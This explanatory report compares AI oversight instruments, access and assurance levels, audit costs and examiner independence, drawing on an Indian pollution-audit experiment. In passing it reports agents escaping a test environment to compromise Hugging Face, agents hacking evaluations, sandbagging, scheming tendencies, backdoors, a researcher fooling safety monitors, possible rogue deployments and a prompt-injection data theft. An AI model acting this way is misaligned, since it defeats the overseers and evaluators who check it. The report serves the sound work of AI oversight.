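# Choosing AI oversight instruments for different triggers: automated evaluation, outside testing, audit and incident investigation

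## What oversight instruments and triggers are

An oversight instrument is a way for AI developers, or the governments that regulate them, to examine an advanced AI model or the company behind it. For example, a developer can run an automated test suite in a few hours, hire experts to attack the model for several weeks, or open its records to auditors for months. A trigger is the event, measured value or date that obliges someone to start an examination.

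A trigger is an event that calls for an examination of an AI system. For example, a new model might score far above its predecessor on a test of hacking skill, or a bank's customers might complain that an AI assistant moved their money without permission. Someone at the developer or the regulator then has to decide what kind of examination is needed, who should carry it out and how soon.

It is important to distinguish three kinds of work. An evaluation measures what a model does. An audit checks whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. An incident investigation explains what happened in a particular event and why.

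The literature uses these words more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes AI systems or the organizations operating them, so an audit contains evaluations. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" to cover exploratory tests and monitoring as well. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) limits model auditing to the time before deployment, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep working long after it. Anyone who orders "an audit" should therefore specify what work it includes.

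### The instruments

In an automated evaluation, software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the responses with little human work. The developer's own engineers usually run it, though anyone who can query the model could. It shows only how the model scores on those tasks and whether the score has changed since the last version. It is less certain that the score means what people take it to mean. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". One known problem is leaked questions, because a model trained on them may simply recall the answers. NIST has started a program that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation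 Program to Benchmark Performance*.

In red-teaming, experts on the developer's staff or hired for the purpose try to make a system misbehave, changing tactics as they learn how it responds. They work on the running system, or on a version with its safeguards switched off, and can find out whether a determined person could get it to do a particular harmful thing. A successful attack shows that this is possible, but if the experts fail, they have shown only that they found no way to do it in the time they had. Rules written for scored tests may not apply to red-teaming. NAAIMES (2026), the network of government AI institutes, left it out of its guidance for evaluators, including the parts that software can run.

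In outside evaluation, people who do not work for the developer design and run the tests. They may use scored tasks, red-teaming or both, and they address the same questions as the developer's staff but have less reason to hope for a particular answer. The industry sees this work as a supplement to internal testing. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes internal teams assessing a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders may then confirm the claims, add independence to the methods and supply missing expertise. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the UK and the US found safety issues when testing models before release, and that the developers then fixed them.

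Continuous monitoring checks whether something is going wrong now in systems already in use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI providers layer it. Fast classifiers (small models that sort text into permitted and suspect) screen inputs and outputs, slower ones re-examine whatever was flagged, and providers periodically review pooled logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Automated monitoring misses a good deal, and the paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Auditors also use "continuous monitoring" to mean watching for changes that would invalidate an earlier conclusion. A company could be very good at detecting current problems and still not notice that its system has changed since the audit.

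In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information reads decision records and security documents, interviews staff and often runs its own tests. Stein and colleagues distinguish governance audits (whether the firm follows its own procedures and the rules that bind it), security audits (whether outsiders can get at its models and data) and model audits. A typical finding, adapted from an example from Brundage and colleagues, would be that the auditors reproduced the company's internal capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for this model. Auditors need something to check against. If a company claims only that it "thought about safety" before a release, verifying the claim is worth very little, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies against outside standards as well as their own promises.

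An incident investigation starts from an event and works backward to its causes. The investigators may come from the developer, from the business that deployed the system, or from outside both. Some incidents involve agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, for instance by browsing or making purchases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need in these cases: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper sorts causes into contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to screen incoming text is a system factor. The agent's mistake of treating the page's text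 as an order is a cognitive error.

A good investigation examines human decisions as well as the technology. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, uses aviation as the model because crash investigators almost always trace the technical failure back to decisions about maintenance, training and communication. Investigators also work to a stricter standard of proof than engineers fixing a bug. Dehghantanha and Homayoun require findings that can survive a challenge in court or before a regulator, so investigators must be able to show where each piece of evidence came from and that nobody altered it. Some of that evidence lasts only moments, and the web page that misled the agent may be gone by the next day.

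Government examination differs from the other instruments mainly in who does it. Officials can test, audit or investigate, and they may have legal powers and security clearances that private examiners lack. Stein and colleagues concluded from nine auditing regimes in other industries that public bodies should take a direct part in tests involving critical risks, sensitive information and access to a model's internals. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and simpler model tests to private firms under public oversight. Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors a larger role throughout, arguing that most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts.

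### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

What an examiner can conclude depends heavily on what they can access. The usual terms describe three levels of access. With black-box access, an examiner sees only a model's inputs and outputs, with gray-box access some of its internals, and with white-box access all of them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define these levels for people who test models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define them for people who investigate incidents, but they use "gray-box" to mean something quite different.

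| Access | Testing a model, after Charnock and colleagues | Investigating an incident, after Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Inputs, outputs and timing; anything more requires the provider's cooperation |
| Gray-box | Some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and the ability to train it further on the tester's own data | Logs, standing instructions to the model, the documents it consulted and records of its tool use, but no weights or training data |
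| White-box | Full view of the internal computations, with the ability to alter them and to retrain the model toward a chosen objective | Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and the records of how the developer built it |

"Gray-box access" means different things for testers and investigators. A tester with gray-box access can see part of the model's internals but may know nothing about how customers used it, while an investigator may know every step the system took during the incident but be unable to see inside the model. Definitions also differ among testers. Charnock and colleagues allow a model's written reasoning under black-box access, while the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it under gray-box. A contract that promises "gray-box access" therefore leaves most of the access undefined unless it names the logs, files and functions the examiner will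 get.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun show the consequences with an invented case. A financial firm uses an AI assistant from another company, and over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The financial firm has the logs and can replay parts of what happened, but it cannot inspect the model. The company that built the model can check whether someone poisoned its training data. The regulator, which has the least stake in the answer, sees only the harmful outputs. It has to infer a cause by probing the system from outside or building a stand-in for it, so its conclusion is much less certain.

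### The four families of trigger

A capability trigger fires when a model can do something that earlier models could not, or when its score on a test passes a set value. Safeguards that suited a weaker model may no longer be enough.

A change trigger fires when somebody alters a system after its assessment. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests between models can raise the risk even when the underlying model stays the same. A change is material if it is large enough to make the earlier assessment unreliable, but the field has not yet agreed on how large that is.

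Incident triggers cover harmful events and near misses, which could have become serious incidents but did not. An incident can begin during a test, as when OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform, according to PYMNTS. Laws differ on which events count as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could have to report such an event to California before anyone is harmed, even if it falls outside the EU definition.

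Calendar triggers start oversight on a set date, whether or not anything has happened. They suit things that decline slowly, such as a company's safety culture, which can weaken for two years without producing an event that anyone would log. Only a scheduled visit is likely to catch that decline. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep reviews of governance and security practices once or twice a year, reviews after events such as releases and incidents, and automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day.

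One event can belong to several families. For example, a developer that gives an existing model the ability to run code has changed the system and probably made it more capable. An event's family also doesn't determine how closely to examine the system. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box testing might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in capability might call for gray-box access and a step-change for white-box access.

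### Cost, independence and depth

Instruments can be compared on three measures. The first is the money, staff time and delay they involve for both the examiner and the developer. Examiners charge fees, which for audits range from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million a year, by one rough estimate. The developer also has to assign engineers to set up secure access and answer questions, and it may have to postpone a release. Delay can also make the results less relevant. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during a long evaluation that the developer releases a version the evaluators never saw.

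An examiner's independence depends on who chooses the examiner, who pays and who decides what is published. Barring fees that depend on the findings helps, but Brundage and colleagues think this is insufficient, because an examiner who hopes for more work from the same client still has a reason to be lenient. Stein and colleagues rank public bodies highest on independence and a company's internal auditors lowest. Internal auditors do well on ready access and available resources, while public bodies are slow to redirect their staff and money.

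The depth of an examination depends on access, time and freedom to follow a lead. Time is often the scarcest. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. With three weeks or less, they write, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and tend to find only the obvious problems. Freedom to follow a lead is easier to overlook when drafting a contract. An examiner who notices something odd in a system outside the agreed scope cannot investigate it unless the contract allows the scope to grow. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company formally keep its commitments without fulfilling their substance.

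### A right answer to the wrong question

Suppose an attacker uses a former contractor's account, which the company forgot to close, to copy a model's weights from internal storage. That evening, the safety team reruns its benchmark of dangerous capabilities and gets the same score as last month. Management reports that testing has found no new risk.

The score may be accurate, but it has no bearing on the breach, which happened because of an open account and would have happened with any model in that folder. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which someone examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. They give a related example in which a developer protects its public product well but leaves the storage behind it exposed, so a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards.

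The company needs an investigator to establish from the access logs who took what, and when. It then needs a security audit to find out how many other old accounts are still open. The benchmark is useful here only if the team runs it with the safeguards off, to get some idea of what the thief can now do.

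## What each instrument costs and how deeply it looks

A company can choose the right kind of examination and still order too little of it. Auditors may spend three weeks with a company or three years, and someone who reads only their conclusion can't tell how thoroughly they looked or how much they took on trust. To make this clear, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident auditors are in a conclusion, given their time, access and methods. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe.

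### The four assurance levels

An AAL-1 audit ("limited assurance") covers one AI system and usually takes a few weeks, occasionally a few months. The auditors query several versions of the model through an API. They can read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before an answer) and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company also provides an overview of its safeguards, an organization chart and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditors then run private tests for dangerous capabilities, do some red-teaming and interview key staff.

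An AAL-1 audit can find capabilities that appear under standard testing methods, such as writing working exploit code, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. It can miss capabilities that take skilled elicitation (work to draw out a model's best performance), and it can't find a system that the company never mentioned. A typical conclusion would be that, in three weeks of testing through an API, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The conclusion should mention the three weeks and the API because the finding would sound much stronger without them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work this light wouldn't qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

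At AAL-2 ("moderate assurance"), auditors spend months with the company and look beyond a single system. They get gray-box access, samples of training logs, records of how the company uses its computing power, and its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. They rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that they are testing the same model customers use. They also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and compare release checklists and decision records with what staff tell them in interviews.

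AAL-2 auditors can therefore catch negligence, cherry-picked results and procedures that exist only on paper. A typical finding at this level is that staff followed the release procedure. But the auditors assume that their samples are representative and that nobody at the company is deceiving them. If a developer secretly trained a second model and gave the auditors complete, honest records of the first, they would reproduce the first model's results and correctly report that the company followed its rules for that model.

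For this reason, AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are much better at finding error than fraud. Financial auditors have had far longer to practice, but Brundage and colleagues note that even they have a weak record of detecting fraud.

AAL-3 ("high assurance") is meant to close that gap. The lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialist subcontractors and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditors have white-box access to every model, see the training data and review major decisions as the company makes them. They also do compute accounting, tracking how the company used its computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as unaccounted-for computing hours. They could then conclude that they had continuously monitored all major training runs and that the company made no undisclosed run above an agreed size. They would catch most concealment, but could still miss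 a scheme that compromised the monitoring equipment or involved several colluding parties. A very skeptical outsider would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4 ("very high assurance") is for cases where auditors must assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to verify an AI safety agreement. Several independent teams would monitor the company continuously, inspect buildings without warning and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Staff could earn a reward for revealing hidden computing power. The auditors could confirm that a company had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion, and could find fairly small hidden training runs. They could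 still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in a well-studied encryption algorithm.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading general-purpose models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies furthest ahead. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

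### What audits and tests cost

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. A three-year AAL-3 audit at $4 million a year, for example, would cost $12 million. They attach "very high uncertainty" to these estimates, and the upper ones are especially speculative because the methods didn't yet exist. Automation may lower prices, but auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the consequences of missing something grow.

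An automated evaluation is far cheaper. Its computing cost is roughly the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts per task, the tokens per attempt (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes) and the price per token. If a model attempts each of 1,000 questions ten times and uses 5,000 tokens per attempt, the test uses 50 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the run costs $500.

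Tests of agents cost more because a single attempt at a long software task can use millions of tokens. With 100 tasks, five attempts at each and 4 million tokens per attempt, the total is 2 billion tokens, or $20,000 at the same assumed price. Prices vary widely between models, so anyone budgeting for a test should redo this calculation with current prices.

Staff time can easily cost more than computing. If two engineers spend five days setting up a run and checking its results, at an assumed $1,000 a day each, they add $10,000, twenty times the computing cost of the question test. Brundage and colleagues list some of the things that take up this time, including software bugs that appear only after hours of running and model updates that providers sometimes make mid-test, which invalidate the earlier results.

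Somebody also has to review what the model did. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes agents that hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in runs that had looked successful. If nobody had checked those runs, the scores would have been too high.

Even so, the agent test in this example costs $30,000 including labor, a tenth of the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. Building a new test from scratch would cost more because experts have to write and try out the tasks. Outside evaluators might not pay the whole computing bill. METR lists several developers that have given it access and tokens, which is also relevant to its independence.

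### What each extra kind of access reveals

The cost of an examination depends partly on how much the examiners can see. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, and match them to the code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This matching is their own interpretation of the code, and they expect to revise it as practices change.

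Access Levels are easy to confuse with assurance levels. An Access Level describes what a tester can see, while an assurance level describes how far a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusion. The numbers don't match either, since AAL-1 auditors can see the scores a model gives to each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues include only from AL2 upward.

At AL1, evaluators have black-box access to the model for at least 20 business days. They also receive its chain of thought, its standing instructions, details of its safeguards and a version without safety training. These extras help them interpret a refusal. A model that declines to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and refuse because of its safety training. If the version without safety training explains it correctly, the evaluators know that only the safeguards prevent users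 from getting the answer.

AL2 adds some gray-box access. Next-word probabilities make rare behavior much easier to measure. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time, a tester who can only read its answers has a 36% chance of never seeing it in 50 attempts, while a tester who can read the probabilities sees the 2% immediately. Training the model further on the evaluators' own data can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't, which gives a better idea of what a determined user could achieve with it.

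At AL3, evaluators get white-box access and can test the model's safety filters separately. They can look for internal signs of sandbagging or for a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. Black-box tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, and Charnock and colleagues note that a tester with only black-box access would struggle to find one even with the full training dataset. However, the evidence for white-box methods comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed commercial model, so their value there still had to be extrapolated from those results.

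Access to documents matters as well as access to the model. With full internal test reports, evaluators can find out whether a developer published only the results with safeguards switched on, which would understate how dangerous the model is without them. But an evaluator with one week can't make much use of a thousand pages of records.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine the training process too, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of recent work. Apollo worries about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. This might appear partway through training and then disappear from view before anyone tests the finished model. Evaluators would therefore test intermediate versions, examine the training data and review how staff responded to warning signs.

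Apollo has already tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. This shows that a tendency can change a lot within one run. The proposal would be most valuable for tendencies that vanish before release, and this example doesn't show one.

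### The case against deeper access

Developers have reasons to refuse some of this access, most obviously the risk of intellectual property theft. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone with access to a model's next-word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture. With white-box access, they might also recover some of the weights. Evaluators who work for several developers could also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

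Outside evaluation also poses a security risk. An evaluator who finds a way around a safety filter could accidentally leak information that criminals want. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think leaks and misuse are unlikely. Outside evaluation also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

Many of the replies come from industries that already let outsiders see valuable secrets. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give evaluators access through a restricted API. It can issue accounts that expire, record every file an evaluator opens, or have people read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. On-site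 work is also practical for AI. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors its AI agents.

Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on Google's servers. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted questions and the model's weights went in. This let AVERI run the test without seeing the weights or showing Google the questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

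*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that the encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and from reviewing each other's code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes nearly a decade of work by more than 400 contributors to develop the software, which future evaluators can now reuse.

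In the pilot, AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was genuine, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model also fit on a single chip, which the largest models don't. An enclave used this way helps keep weights and test questions from leaking during black-box testing, but it doesn't make the testing any deeper or help an auditor find out whether managers ignored a warning.

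The objection about delay is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contract terms and a dedicated liaison at the developer, which would shorten the negotiations but not the testing. Apollo argues that its training reviews wouldn't delay a release because they would run alongside the training. Tests of the finished model can't run during training, so if they need 20 business days, the developer must either have a near-final version ready four weeks before release or release later.

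### The supply of examiners

A developer that accepts all this still has to find someone to do the work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its US counterpart had substantially fewer resources. METR's June progress report reported further hiring, including researchers and a chief operating officer, but gave no new total.

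Demand for outside audits is growing quickly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The companies set January dates for their control standards, so the auditors may start before they have those standards to check against. From 2028, an Illinois law will also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission outside audits.

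Brundage and colleagues thought existing organizations could probably cover the industry at the lower assurance levels if they drew on large professional firms and university researchers, but could not immediately meet demand if every company sought the highest levels.

The shortage is less severe in conventional security. Companies can already hire experienced firms to test their networks or certify their security practices, but far fewer people know how to assess the protection of model weights or attacks specific to AI. Some of the conventional firms are moving into AI, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who checks their work. Desai heads a firm that sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting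 careful ones. The worry is reasonable, because if six companies need auditors within weeks and few people are qualified, some of the work may go to firms that can produce a report but can't properly test a model.

### What examiners have done so far

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In March 2026, METR (2026) published another such review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic shared an unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates research and development.

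An examiner can learn a lot by reading a developer's report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. The fault was in Anthropic's argument, so no benchmark of the model would have revealed it.

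METR went further in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and used non-public information about how staff worked with them. It concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

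A researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's written reasoning.

This pilot falls somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2, as Brundage and colleagues define them. METR examined internal models and company safeguards, as AAL-2 auditors would, but it had one month, and AAL-2 calls for several. The pilot is far from an AAL-3 audit, in which the lead auditor would stay for years and could examine anything.

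Incident investigations follow a different timetable, because the examiners can't choose when to start. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR carried out an independent investigation. It spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published the investigation four weeks after agreeing its scope with OpenAI.

The table below compares the main instruments. The audit prices are rough estimates from Brundage and colleagues, and the automated evaluation price comes from the assumptions in the worked example above.

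| Instrument | Price | Elapsed time | Access | Faults that examiners can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluation | About $10,000 to $30,000 with staff time, using an existing test | Hours to run, days to check | Black-box | Known dangerous capabilities; changes in score since the last version |
| Outside evaluation, including red-teaming | Probably less than an AAL-1 audit, which adds document review and interviews | Under a week to 20 business days or more | Usually black-box, sometimes deeper | Capabilities and weak safeguards that the developer's own tests missed |
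| AAL-1 audit | $300,000 to $600,000 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, next-word scores and some internal documents | Obvious dangerous capabilities; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork |
| AAL-2 audit | $1 million or more | Several months | Gray-box, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; procedures that staff don't follow |
| AAL-3 audit | Several million dollars a year | Several years | White-box, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs |
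| AAL-4 audit | Several million dollars a year | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Incident investigation | Depends on the event | Four weeks in the Hugging Face case | Logs, transcripts, documents and staff | The causes of one event |

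## How independent the examiner is

An examiner with plenty of time and access can find a serious fault and still write a mild report, because the company will decide whether to hire them again. Readers can't see this happen, so they should ask about the arrangements that make it more or less likely: who chose the examiner, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls access, who may edit or withhold the findings, and whether future work depends on a good result.

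### Six questions about any examination

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that leading AI developers largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays for it and what the public learns. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", and the members decide when an assessment is appropriate.

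The choice of examiner matters even if every candidate is honest. Suppose three auditors each have a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. A company that hires one of them has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If it can hire all three and publish only the report it likes best, its chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the auditors' errors are unrelated. Requiring companies to disclose every audit they commission would prevent this.

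An auditor who charges a fixed fee of $1 million and hopes to do four more audits for the same client could lose $4 million in future fees by displeasing that client. Selling the client consulting as well can increase the amount at risk. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI evaluators from selling advice on how to fix the problems they find.

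An evaluator's need for access can create the same pressure, even when no money is involved. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test its next model, so they may avoid findings that would annoy the developer. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models without permission may lose their access or face legal threats.

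A developer that controls access can influence the conclusion by withholding unfavorable evidence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators write down their questions, methods and evidence needs before testing starts, and record and explain any later changes. They would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result. If a company withheld its training records, evaluators would then say publicly that they couldn't reach a conclusion, instead of passing the company based on what it chose to show.

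Companies have good reasons to see a draft before publication, such as correcting factual errors and pointing out trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues want the audit record to include the company's objections and the auditors' responses. But a company that is allowed to remove sensitive details, such as a server address, could use that right to remove a failed test.

The table gives the usual answers for five kinds of examiner, although a particular contract or law can change them.

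| Question | Internal team | Paid auditor | Unpaid non-profit | Insurer's examiner | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the examiner? | Developer | Developer | Developer, by invitation | Insurer | Government |
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | Donors | Insurer, out of premiums | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope? | Developer | Both, by contract | Non-profit, within the access offered | Insurer, for the risks it covers | Institute, within its access and mandate |
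| Who controls access? | Developer | Developer, within the contract | Developer | Developer, but refusal may cost it the insurance | Developer, unless a law compels access |
| Who can edit or withhold findings? | Developer | Depends on the contract | Depends on the agreement | Insurer, which has little reason to publish | Government |
| What could a bad result cost the examiner? | Goodwill of their employer | The next contract | Access to the next model | The customer, if other insurers are less strict | Access to the next model, where access is voluntary |

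Internal teams are the least independent examiners. Brundage and colleagues don't consider even a separate internal audit department independent enough to give credible assurance on its own. An internal team is still often the quickest way to find a fault, but outsiders have little reason to believe it when it reports that there are none.

A non-profit that takes no fees from developers depends on them much less for money than for access, though it may receive help in kind, such as the free tokens that developers have given METR. A government institute relies on neither fees nor donors, but if it tests models by voluntary agreement, the developer can still decline to share the next one. Government institutes also tend to publish little. Brundage and colleagues single out the UK AI Security Institute for sharing a relatively large, though still limited, amount about its methods and findings.

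### The EU definition and the AEF-1 standard

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to use "independent external" evaluators for many of their models. These evaluators, whether people or organizations, must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates, and must be free from the developer's control when they reach conclusions or make recommendations. The code mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to protect that freedom.

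This definition covers payment and control over conclusions, but it doesn't stop the developer from choosing the evaluator. The code also sets no threshold at which a fee creates dependence, though a firm that earns 2% of its revenue from a developer would probably qualify as independent and one that earns 80% probably wouldn't. The definition doesn't cover publication either, so a contract could let evaluators reach their conclusions freely but forbid them to publish.

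AEF-1 is a more detailed standard for outside evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI, SecureBio and other evaluation organizations founded in December 2025. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it meets the standard's main requirements.

Evaluators must first have enough access and resources. SecureBio asks for a model as close as possible to the planned release version, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. Evaluators must also minimize conflicts of interest. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money from them, but it always discloses the arrangement and never accepts funding that depends on the results. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the standard is also that evaluators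 should not take part if they or their immediate family members directly own shares in the company.

Evaluators must also keep control of their methods, analysis and writing, and explain what they did in enough detail for readers to interpret the results. They may withhold dangerous information and trade secrets. SecureBio lets developers check a draft for confidential business information but does not let them remove unfavorable findings. If it redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

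AEF-1 therefore goes further than the EU definition on editing, and is much clearer about what an evaluator should disclose. But developers can still choose and pay the evaluator. The standard is also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes these terms can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on whether these arrangements change what auditors report comes from factory pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment there, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the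 regulator.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

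The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat readings, known as back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

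Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's audits under each system. This suggests that the improvement came from the new arrangements rather than from more honest auditors.

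About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, and they argue that the changes reinforce one another. Back-checks alone would be weak if plants could still hire auditors with a reputation for leniency, and random assignment would do little if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

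### What carries over to AI

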